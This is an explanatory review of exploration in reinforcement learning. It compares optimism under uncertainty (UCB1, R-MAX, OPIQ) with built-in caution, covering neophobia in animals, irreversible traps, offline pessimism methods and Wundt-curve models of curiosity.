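# Built-in caution versus optimism under uncertainty in reinforcement-learning exploration

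## Exploration, novelty and danger: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment, picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The action also affects the next state, and therefore the rewards the agent can get later.

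The agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can over time. Most versions of the problem give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that, so a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the *value* of a state is the average return from that state when the agent follows its policy. For example, the edge of a cliff has a higher value under a policy of turning back than under one of walking forward. Many algorithms learn to predict value and use the predictions to choose actions, which lets them start learning before a distant reward arrives.

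Reward need not come from the outside world. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, warns against picturing the agent as a whole animal or robot. The agent is the component that handles reward-based learning, and the reward signal comes from the animal's own nervous system. The mathematics doesn't require reward to be food or money, so novelty can be rewarding too. Barto quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote about artificial curiosity in 1991, on how little extra machinery this requires: "There is no need for devising a separate system". It is much less clear whether a single reward number can represent danger as easily.

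An agent has to explore because it only knows the rewards of actions it has tried. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 1, while lever B gives 2 on average but happened to give 0 the one time the agent tried it. An agent that always chooses the lever with the better record will pull A forever and never learn that B is better. One crude remedy is to act at random now and then, but the agent is then as likely to pull a lever it knows is bad as one it knows nothing about.

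### Bonuses and optimism

An *exploration bonus* is extra reward that an agent gives itself for visiting unfamiliar or poorly predicted states. The bonus encourages the agent to explore what it has yet to learn.

The older form relies on counting. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method by Strehl and Littman that adds β/√N to the estimated reward, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and β is a constant. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. The method uses a square root because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how wrong the estimate may still be.

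Counting visits works poorly when states rarely repeat, as with camera images, so a second kind of bonus equals the error of a learned prediction. In random network distillation, which *SuS* (2026) summarises, a neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce that list. The second network's error, and therefore the bonus, is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones. A related method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, rewards the agent for errors in predicting the results of its actions. *Count Counts* (2025) still uses counting, adapting it to train language models to reason, and filters the bonus because an indiscriminate one encouraged aimless exploration.

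Neither form of bonus ever falls below zero. Unfamiliarity can raise the appeal of a state, and it can never lower it.

The count bonus is based on a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, under which the agent acts as if an untried option were as good as the evidence allows. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the principle to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985 and writes the optimistic estimate as the observed average plus its uncertainty. A well-known rule of this kind, UCB1, scores each option by its average reward plus √(2 log t / N), where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times the option has been tried, and picks the option with the highest score. Because log t keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected option slowly rises until the agent tries it again.

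An example with two levers shows why this works. Suppose the agent has pulled the first lever thousands of times and knows that it gives an average reward of 1.0, while the second has averaged 0.8 over four pulls. With a bonus of 1/√N, the second lever's score is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so the agent pulls it. If its true average is 0.8, the score falls to 1.0 by the twenty-fifth pull and the agent returns to the first lever, having lost 0.2 on each of 25 pulls, or 5 in all. If its true average is 1.5, further pulls will reveal this and the agent will get the higher reward from then on. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the approach "win-win" because the agent either gets a high reward or greatly reduces its uncertainty.

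The argument depends on that figure of 5. An optimistic agent can recover from a mistake because the loss is limited and the agent remains free to do something else. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) makes the underlying assumption explicit, which is that later gains can offset early mistakes. The paper studies an agent that may either act or abstain, where acting can do unlimited harm. It proves that for some reward functions and some distributions of situations, an algorithm that always acts on the first round has infinite expected regret, where regret is the shortfall against the best available choice. The result requires extreme situations to be common enough that their average severity is infinite, which is a strong condition. But it shows that the loss from a mistake, which the optimist treats as small, can outweigh everything else.

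### Neophobia

Many animals start out cautious. They show *neophobia*, which means they avoid something, or hesitate to approach it, because it is unfamiliar. Biologists usually measure neophobia as a delay. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) timed how long 1,439 birds of 136 species took to touch familiar food, once with a strange object beside it and once without. Species with narrow diets hesitated more than generalists, and migratory species hesitated more than non-migratory ones. The pattern makes sense if caution protects an animal passing through unfamiliar places, even though it also keeps the animal from discovering some food and nesting sites.

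Neophobia is hard to model as just a negative exploration bonus because the evidence is mixed. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, call it a puzzle that many experiments show animals seeking novelty and just as many show them avoiding it, sometimes in the same species, such as rats. A delay in approaching something new is also hard to interpret. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, point out that an animal slow to enter a new place may simply have little urge to explore it. For example, two birds may wait equally long, one because it expects a predator and the other because it is not very hungry.

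### Ignorance, chance and traps

An agent that expects a predator has a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it has any experience. Experience then changes those probabilities, but how far it can change them depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data, while *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the environment and cannot. Tossing a bent coin involves both. After a thousand tosses, an agent could learn that the coin lands heads about 70% of the time, but it still couldn't be sure how the next toss would land.

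Exploration helps only with epistemic uncertainty, but bonuses do not always distinguish it from inherent randomness. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank, or play with it, which makes the display show random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. Under their version of the count bonus, every policy that maximises the total bonus over 64 steps or more skips the inspection and earns its bonus from the random display. A reward for surprising observations has the same effect at every discount factor. The example is artificial, and the result concerns which policies maximise the rewards, not what a given algorithm would do in training.

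Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can also hide danger. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal odds. An agent that averages the two possibilities into one model will treat the gate as opening on half of all tries, so a few tries would almost certainly get it through. In fact, the agent has a 50% chance of never getting home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use a small counterexample to prove that a policy can be safe under the averaged model but unsafe under the beliefs that were averaged.

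A locked gate of this sort creates a *trap*, a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly. In an *ergodic environment*, by contrast, the agent can get back to every state from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel describe this as a world where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They note that nearly all exploration methods assume ergodicity and that authors tend to present the assumption as a harmless technicality, although a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover. (Some authors define the term more strictly, requiring that no fixed policy can leave the agent stuck in separate regions.) *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) says more bluntly that much of the field "assumes away the problem". When an environment has no way back, researchers commonly reset it at the end of each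 *episode*, a run of steps after which the agent starts afresh.

Ordinary reward maximisation can still avoid traps. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with two routes. The safe route earns 80 points a trip. The direct route earns 90, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that somebody in the crowd destroys the robot, which brings the average to about 89. The direct route is better if each trip is judged separately, but a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred trips. The problem is largely that judging trips separately ignores the future rewards the robot loses if it is destroyed. Adding up discounted rewards over all future trips takes that loss into account. At a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, the direct route is still slightly ahead, 817 to 800, but at 0.95 the safe route leads, 1,600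 to about 1,497. The robot then chooses the safe route without any built-in fear of crowds, because future rewards count for more, though it has to know about the 1% risk.

### The door example

A small problem puts these pieces together. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is in a room that pays 1 per step, so staying there forever is worth 10. The room has one unopened door. Behind it is either a room that pays 2 per step, worth 20, or, with probability p, a trap that pays 0 forever. The agent can do one of three things:

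- stay where it is;
- open the door, which takes it through at once, so that the new room's pay begins with the current step;
- look, which uses up one step without pay, reveals what is behind the door and lets the agent choose again afterwards.

The uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since a single look removes it. The problem is hard because the trap has no exit. In an environment with a way back, the agent can learn about an option by trying it. If the trap let the agent return after one step, opening the wrong door would leave it with 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 10, the same as it would have after looking and deciding to stay.

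It matters whether an agent can look before it commits. Liaw and Plaut discuss a harsher puzzle, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions is boundlessly good and the other boundlessly bad. The agent can only guess, so caution doesn't help. Real animals can often learn something before they commit. In *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, Modlinska and Stryjek (2016) filmed rats on a Polish farm. The rats walked up to pellets, sniffed and left without taking one far more often when the flavour was new than when it was familiar. By the third day, the delay in taking the new food had disappeared.

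### Four places for caution, and three claims about danger

Suppose that an agent in front of the door declines to open it. Its caution can come from four places.

Caution may come from the agent's starting beliefs or values, as when it assigns a high p or begins with a low estimate for anything it has not tried. Starting beliefs or values can also make an agent optimistic, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts high initial value estimates as an implicit bonus. Wrong starting beliefs can do real damage. In a test in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), one of two levers pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in risky worlds the better-paying lever is also a trap. Agents whose prior treated the world as mostly safe kept pulling the trapped lever and had high rates of catastrophe.

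An agent with ordinary beliefs can also be cautious because of its objective. It might maximise *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary average, while a small α makes the objective depend almost entirely on the trap. Moldovan and Abbeel instead keep the agent's exploration bonus but restrict it to policies that leave it able to get home with at least a set probability.

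A third place to build in caution is the reward. The designer can subtract points for entering the trap, or for coming near it, and let the agent maximise reward as usual. The last place, which is easy to overlook, is the rules for ending an episode. If the trap ends the run and the agent counts no reward after that, falling in forfeits all later reward. If the run restarts in the first room and the agent keeps counting reward across the restart, the agent can leave the trap, so the same agent with the same rewards has little reason to avoid falling in.

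Because these routes can lead to the same behaviour, an agent's hesitation does not show whether it needs a *danger term*. A danger term is a quantity, separate from novelty and task reward, that lowers the value of states expected to cause harm. The phrase "a danger term is needed" also combines three separate claims.

One view is that an agent must estimate danger separately, with a forecast of harm alongside its forecast of reward. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent learns one value function for reward and another for cost, and explores using optimistic estimates of both, subject to a limit on cost. The case for separate estimates is strongest when there is such a limit, because you can't tell from a single number combining reward and cost whether the agent has stayed within it. Without a limit, an accurate forecast of reward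 already accounts for any reward lost to harm.

A different claim is that danger must enter the reward separately, as a penalty beyond the future reward the agent misses. The delivery robot counts against this, and so does *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026), which finds that the value of continuing can by itself produce conservative behaviour near an inescapable failure. The agent in that model knows the odds, has two actions and faces a single boundary, so the finding covers an agent that already knows where the boundary is. It is less reassuring about a beginner, because an agent that has not yet found any reward has no expected future reward to lose, so by its own estimate falling into a trap is no loss.

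The remaining claim is that the danger signal must be *innate*, in place before any experience. Traps support this claim, because an animal that dies of its first mistake can't learn from it. Dorfman and colleagues report that rat pups fear fox urine without having learned to, and that young animals begin with broad, imprecise fears that experience then narrows. But they regard neophobia as a mixture of these innate fears and learned fears that have generalised to similar things, so hesitation before a new object is weak evidence of anything innate. Innate caution also doesn't have to be a danger term. It could be a pessimistic prior, since an agent that starts with a high p can leave the door shut while maximising one ordinary reward.

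## Starting values: optimism and pessimism about the untried

The simplest belief an agent can have about an untried action is a single number estimating the action's worth. Many algorithms store such an estimate, called a *Q-value*, for every *state-action pair*, meaning a particular action in a particular state. The Q-value estimates the return from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its starting Q-values determine which actions it tries.

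### R-MAX

R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in *R-max* (2002), starts with the most optimistic values possible. The agent models its environment as a table of the reward each action gives and the state it leads to. At first, every entry gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. The agent has to know the maximum reward in advance.

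In the version that Strehl, Li and Littman analyse in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009), the algorithm works like this:

1. Give every state-action pair the highest possible value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at a discount factor of 0.9.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest Q-value.
3. Record the reward and the next state, and add one to the count for that pair.
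4. When the count reaches a threshold m, replace the optimistic assumption about the pair with the average reward and the frequencies of the next states in those m samples.
5. Recalculate the Q-values in the updated model and carry on.

The threshold is usually more than one because results can be random. The recalculation spreads optimism back to earlier states. If an untried action valued at 10 is three steps away, moving towards it has a value of at least 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 7.3, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach it.

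Brafman and Tennenholtz argue that an R-MAX agent always either does well or learns something. Its model never underestimates an unknown reward, so the return it predicts is at least what the best policy could really earn. If the agent stays among pairs it knows, the model is accurate and the agent earns roughly the predicted return, which is close to the best possible. If it tries an unknown pair, it may earn little, but it collects one of the samples it needs. They prove that if the agent's average reward over a planning period falls short of the best by more than α, the agent has at least an α/R_max chance of trying an unknown pair in that period, where R_max is the maximum reward. There are finitely many pairs and each needs only m samples, so these shortfalls eventually stop.

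Strehl and colleagues turn this into a limit on *sample complexity*, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worth more than ε less than the best policy from the state it is in. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, R-MAX has at most

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

such steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the expression comes to 200 million, and the paper concedes that worst-case bounds of this kind can be far too conservative in practice. The important part is how the number grows. Doubling the number of states only multiplies it by four.

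The guarantee means little when the agent can enter a trap. Suppose an R-MAX agent already knows its own room in the door example, opens the door and falls into the trap. Opening the door was a mistake, so the count of bad steps rises by one. It never rises again, because even the best policy from inside the trap earns 0. The agent's sample complexity is therefore one, even though it can earn nothing from then on. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not limit how badly the agent acts on its bad steps.

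Brafman and Tennenholtz's original guarantee has the same problem for a different reason. They judge a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If that state is a trap with a reward of 0, every policy scores 0 and any behaviour meets the standard. They defend this choice with a case much like the door, in which one wrong action leads to a state of very low value. They argue that an agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action, and conclude that their results are interesting mainly in ergodic environments. This seems fair, but it depends on the agent having no prior knowledge. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* formalizes the difficulty as a theorem about destruction.

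R-MAX can use some prior knowledge. Strehl and colleagues let the designer start a state-action pair below the maximum, provided the starting value is never below the true one. A designer who knows that a corridor is dull can therefore make the agent less likely to explore it. But if the designer only suspects a trap behind the door, lowering the starting value would forfeit the guarantee, because the door might lead to the good room.

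### Networks that start out pessimistic

A table with an entry for every state-action pair is impractical when states are camera images, so a *deep Q-network* (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate the Q-values. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, point out that the usual ways of initialising a network give outputs near zero. If rewards are never negative, zero is the lowest possible return, so the network's initial estimates are pessimistic for every action in every state.

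One example has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. Both Q-values start at zero, so a greedy agent picks its first action at random. The chosen action's estimate then rises above zero while the other's stays at zero, so an agent that first picks the action with reward 0.1 will pick it forever.

An exploration bonus doesn't fix this by itself. The bonus is part of the reward, so the agent receives it only after taking the action. In the example, the bonus raises the estimated value of the first action even further above that of the untried one. The bonus can attract the agent to something new only if the network generalises from states where the agent has already collected it, and nobody controls how the network does that.

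Whether a starting value of zero is pessimistic depends on the rewards. Suppose the designer of the door example subtracts 2 from every reward. Staying is then worth −10, the good room 0 and the trap −20. Because the run never ends, this doesn't change the best policy. But an agent that starts the door at zero now values it as highly as the good room and opens it, whereas with the original rewards it would have stayed. The agent was cautious because its starting value was low relative to the original rewards, and subtracting 2 removed that caution even though the door is as dangerous as before.

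Raising the bias of a network's output layer, a constant added to each output, can make its initial estimates optimistic, but training can remove that optimism even for states the agent has never visited. The estimates all share the same weights, so when training lowers them for visited states, it also changes them for unvisited ones. A table avoids this problem because lowering one entry leaves the others alone. Rashid and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten small networks whose output bias starts at 3. After training on a few data points, the networks disagree widely about inputs away from the data, and their outputs there are not guaranteed to remain high.

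### OPIQ

Rashid and colleagues leave the network pessimistic and add the optimism separately. Their algorithm, Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning (OPIQ), uses

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

where Q(s, a) is the network's estimate and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. C sets the amount of optimism and M sets how fast it fades. With C = 10 and M = 2, the addition is 10 for an untried action, 2.5 after one try, 1.1 after two and 0.1 after nine. Training the network can't wash this optimism out because it comes from a count.

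The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to *bootstrap*, which means learning one estimate from another. Choosing actions with Q⁺ makes the agent try whatever it has not yet tried in the current state. For bootstrapping, a DQN learns to predict an action's reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. OPIQ uses Q⁺ for that next value, so an untried action in a state raises the value of the actions leading there, which gives the agent a reason to return. OPIQ also keeps the usual β/√N bonus in the reward. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for problems small enough for a table, this combination learns efficiently, and that it can fail on simple problems without either the bonus or the optimism in choosing actions.

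They tested OPIQ on three tasks with rare rewards:

- In a chain of 100 states, a DQN with only the β/√N bonus could not reliably find the goal at the far end. Setting the output bias to 1 helped it a lot. Agents that subtracted a constant from every reward never found the goal and settled for a smaller reward in the other direction.
- In a maze that the agent sees as an image, OPIQ found the goal and none of the rival methods did. Raising the bias or subtracting a constant made very little difference here.
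- In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time. The other methods explored significantly fewer.

The best evidence that optimism makes the difference comes from the maze, where a stripped-down version of OPIQ found the goal even though it differed from the bonus-only DQN only in being optimistic when choosing actions. The evidence from Montezuma's Revenge is weaker because it comes from only four runs. All the experiments were episodic, so an agent that made a fatal move lost at most the rest of one episode. They therefore don't show whether this much optimism is worth the risk when a loss is permanent.

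### Starting values at the door

In the door example, suppose the agent knows that it receives a reward of 1 for each step in its room, so staying has a Q-value of 10. That leaves only the starting value of opening the door to set.

A greedy agent with a starting value of 20 opens the door whatever the odds. Its average return is 20(1 − p), which is 18 if p is 0.1 and 2 if p is 0.9. R-MAX behaves this way, and so does OPIQ with C = 20.

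With a starting value of 0, the agent never opens the door. Even at p = 0.01, when opening would be worth 19.8 on average, it stays in its room and earns 10. OPIQ with C below 10 does the same.

An agent with a starting value of 10 is indifferent, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. If it chooses at random, it faces the same tie at every step and will almost certainly open the door eventually. If it favours its current action, it will stay forever.

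Experience doesn't help either extreme agent, because the optimist learns about the trap too late to act on what it learns, and the pessimist never collects the data that could prove its pessimism wrong.

A starting value can still carry information about danger. When an agent compares opening a door with staying, a starting value of v has the same effect as believing that the door hides a trap with probability p = 1 − v/20. If nine in ten such doors hide a trap, a designer could use a starting value of 2, and the agent would stay in its room even without a danger term.

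But looking is never worthwhile to an agent that has only the single number v. Suppose the agent knows that looking takes one step and earns no reward. Looking is then worth 0.9 times the larger of 10 and v, so the agent would always do better by taking the larger one immediately. To recognize the value of looking, an agent has to treat the good room and the trap as separate possibilities, as it can with a prior over whole environments.

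The agent would also choose a starting value of 10 if it assumed that the unknown resembles the known. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind for agents, such as a spacecraft leaving its home planet, that reach a state they did not know existed. The rule gives the new state the average value of all the known ones. The agent at the door knows one room, worth 10, so its average is 10.

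The average is an optimistic starting value in Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, although they call it noninformative. Like R-MAX, the algorithm needs starting values that are at least as high as the true ones. The average meets this requirement only because they assume that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state (the "homeland condition"). They prove that multiplying the average by any number below 1 can break the requirement. The upper estimates for known states also start at the maximum, so their average is close to the maximum early in training.

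Their assumption fits the door example badly because it would rule out a room worth 20, leaving the agent with no reason to open the door. The agent also assigns the average only after it has arrived somewhere new, and it returns to its first state at the end of each episode. So the rule helps an agent that has already gone through a door, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should go through one that locks behind it.

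### Learning from a fixed dataset

All of these agents could test their guesses, but in *offline reinforcement learning* the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as the records of past clinical trials, and can't collect more data. The usual advice therefore reverses, and the agent subtracts an uncertainty term from its estimates instead of adding one.

Some estimates are too high by luck, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick one of those. Further trials would correct the mistake, but an agent learning offline can't run any, so the mistake stays in its policy. Optimism also loses its main benefit, since the agent has no later decision in which to use what it finds out.

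The *lower confidence bound* (LCB) rule is a simple algorithm based on this reasoning. As Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari describe it in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), the rule scores each of K levers by

average reward − √(log(K/δ) / 2N)

and picks the highest score. N is the number of times the lever appears in the data, and δ is a small number that controls how often the bounds may be wrong. Suppose that δ = 0.05, that lever A averaged 0.7 over 400 pulls and that lever B gave 1.0 on its only pull. The uncertainty terms are 0.07 for A and 1.36 for B. LCB therefore scores A at 0.63 and B at −0.36 and picks A. The optimistic version of the rule adds the same terms, which gives 0.77 and 2.36, so it picks B. Each LCB score is a level that the lever's true average very probably exceeds, so the rule picks the lever with the best assured reward.

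The case for pessimism is more limited than this example suggests. Sentenac and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xiao and colleagues that the optimistic and pessimistic rules do about equally well offline when their worst-case results are compared with the best lever. LCB does better against the *logging policy*, the behaviour that produced the data. In the example, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case shortfall on a single pull is about 1 for the optimistic rule and at most 0.05 for LCB. This comparison matters because the logging policy is often the one already in use, and few hospitals would want a new policy that does worse than their current treatment.

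LCB is a sort of mathematical neophobia, and it does not represent harm. It lowers lever B's score because B has been pulled only once, and would lower it just as much if B were perfectly safe. If some of the 400 pulls of A had produced terrible results, they would affect LCB only through A's average.

Pessimism about the untried can also be built into the reward. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an earlier algorithm, MOPO, does this. The agent learns a model from the dataset and then trains inside that model with r̂ − λu as its reward, where r̂ is the reward the model predicts, u is the model's uncertainty and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The λu term penalises the agent for going where the data are sparse, whether or not it is dangerous there.

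### From pessimism back to optimism

A pessimistic agent is at a disadvantage once it can collect data again. If the pessimistic rule, LCB, starts with the wrong lever, it may never try the best one, so its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Over long runs, the optimistic rule's worst-case loss grows only with the square root of that number. But the optimistic rule will still pull an untried lever in the last round, when the information is useless.

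Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO, switches between the two rules using an exploration budget. It first sets a benchmark slightly below the reward that LCB's first choice is very likely to give. Each LCB pull adds a fixed amount to the budget. An optimistic pull can use up the budget, because OTO compares a lower bound on that pull's reward with the benchmark, and the bound may fall short. OTO also adds in advance the amounts from the LCB pulls it could still make before the end. It follows the optimistic rule when the budget is positive and LCB otherwise.

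In the example with levers A and B, with OTO's main parameter set to 1, the agent pulls B straight away if it has seven rounds or more and pulls A every time if it has six or fewer. If the agent doesn't know how many rounds it has, it assumes two and doubles that number each time play continues past it. Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any point. Their proof covers only levers, where a bad pull loses one round's reward. This budget would badly underestimate the possible loss from opening the door, because a trap forfeits the reward of every later round.

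With neural networks, the move online can go wrong in another way. Suppose an agent's best action is really worth 10, but pessimistic training has left its estimate at 4. If the agent tries an action worth 6, that action looks better, and the agent may abandon the best one. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes overly pessimistic values as a possible cause of collapse during online training, and discusses a method that prevents it by leaving the offline policy unchanged. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to other causes, namely prediction errors on the original data that grow out of control and Q-values that diverge.

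The 2026 paper on the optimism-pessimism trade-off finds that the right amount of caution depends on how much the task has changed. In its first experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the simulated robot's online task matched the one in the data. When the researchers changed the physics and the rewards, the most optimistic policy did best. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

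The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different values of λ, and a controller chooses among them at every step based on the current state. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. The next best method in the main comparison averaged 71.9 and 59.4, but it had trained from scratch without offline data. On changed tasks, the policy the controller chose most often was used for only 42% of steps on average, which suggests that no single value of λ was right throughout.

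HiP3 still performs worse for a while when online training begins, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots. The controller is also optimistic, because it scores each policy by its estimated reward plus an uncertainty bonus. It may therefore run a policy partly because that policy has little experience behind it. Some policies in the pool are cautious, but the agent learns when to use them by trial and error.

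## Agents whose interest in novelty rises and then falls

An exploration bonus makes unfamiliar things more attractive, while the pessimistic penalties of offline learning make them less attractive, and both effects grow as things become less familiar. Psychologists have long described a different pattern in people and animals, who like moderately new things and dislike extremely new ones. Some researchers have built this pattern into the reward of artificial agents, which seems to let a single number encourage both curiosity and caution.

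### From Wundt to Berlyne

The pattern originally described responses to the strength of a stimulus rather than its novelty. In the 1870s the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at medium strength and unpleasant when too strong. For example, a warm bath is nicer than a tepid one, but a scalding one hurts. Plotting pleasure against strength gives an upside-down U, known as the *Wundt curve*.

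Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, describes how the psychologist Daniel Berlyne built on this idea in 1960. Berlyne argued that too little stimulation leads to boredom and too much to anxiety, and that curiosity arises in between. Stimulation, in his theory, depends on novelty, uncertainty, complexity and conflict (when something prompts incompatible responses). He thought something was less novel the more often and recently an animal had met it, and the more it resembled things the animal already knew.

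Even earlier, William James thought that curiosity drives an animal to explore, while fear turns it away from the risks of the unfamiliar. In *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, Sun, Qian and Miao (2022) explain the curve with a similar pair of forces, a reward system and an anxiety-aversion system. They offer this as an extension of Berlyne's theory, drawing on a model by Spielberger and Starr in which a stimulus can cause pleasant and unpleasant feelings at once.

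These accounts differ on what an animal does when something is too stimulating. In Wu's summary of Berlyne, the animal withdraws, whereas Sun and colleagues write that it explores the thing to get rid of the unpleasant feeling. If they are right, anxiety could lead an animal to approach whatever alarmed it.

### Curious design agents

Around 2001, Rob Saunders and John Gero of the University of Sydney built the curve into software agents that explored and judged designs. They measured a picture's novelty with a *self-organising map*, a grid of cells that each store a typical pattern. When an agent sees a picture, it finds the best-matching cell and shifts that cell's pattern slightly towards the picture. Over time, the map represents the kinds of picture the agent has seen often. A picture's novelty is how much it differs from the pattern in its best-matching cell.

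*Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* describes one such agent, which explored the looping patterns of a Spirograph, a drawing toy with geared wheels. The agent changed the settings, looked at the result, and made smaller changes when the result was more novel, so it spent more time among settings that gave varied pictures. In another experiment, a society of agents searched for novelty in images that a program evolved, and each agent's interest peaked at a certain level of novelty.

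The same approach worked for other kinds of design. The agent in *Designing for Interest and Novelty* (2001) explored how the behaviour of crowds affects the performance of doorways. In *Curious agents and situated design evaluations*, Saunders and Gero had curious agents evaluate the curating of an art exhibition. Nothing these agents looked at could harm them, so their declining interest in very novel things was closer to taste than to caution.

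### The formula

Saunders wrote the curve as a reward minus a punishment:

H(n) = R_max / (1 + e^(−ρ_R(n − R_min))) − P_max / (1 + e^(−ρ_P(n − P_min)))

Here n is the novelty, which we can take to run from 0 to 1, and H is the agent's interest. Each half of the formula is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that climbs from near zero to a ceiling. The formula has six parameters:

- R_max and P_max are the ceilings of the reward and the punishment.
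- ρ_R and ρ_P are the slopes, which set how sharply each sigmoid climbs.
- R_min and P_min are the thresholds. Wu calls them the minimum novelty to be rewarded or punished, although each is really the point where the sigmoid reaches half its ceiling.

Interest rises and then falls because the reward has a lower threshold than the punishment. With both slopes at 10, thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 and a reward ceiling of 1, the formula gives these values:

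| Novelty | Interest, punishment ceiling 1 | Interest, punishment ceiling 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.43 |

With a punishment ceiling of 1, the agent prefers moderate novelty but is equally interested in a blank wall and something extremely novel. With a ceiling of 1.5, it prefers the wall to the extremely novel thing. An upside-down U in interest therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids extreme novelty. Whether it does depends on how the designer sets the punishment ceiling relative to the reward ceiling.

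In *Generating Persuasive Visual Storylines for Promotional Videos*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2019) note that setting the formula's six parameters by hand takes time and expert knowledge, and must be redone when the context changes. They used the formula to predict how persuasive a product video would be, and learned the parameters from viewers' opinions of 20 videos, with more than 30 responses to each. Their complete method scored 9.9% higher for persuasiveness with human testers than the best existing method. Such ratings are easy to collect, but to fit a punishment ceiling that protects an agent from harm, a designer would need data on how often new things turn out to be harmful.

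### Curious game characters

Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher used the curve as a reward for reinforcement learning. They wanted the background characters in online games, such as guards and shopkeepers, to find new things to do as players changed the world around them. *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents* describes how such a character works:

1. It observes the state of the world and identifies what has changed since the last observation. Each change is an *event*.
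2. It calculates the event's novelty and uses the Wundt curve to turn this into a level of interest.
3. It treats the interest as a reward and updates its policy.
4. It picks its next action from the policy.

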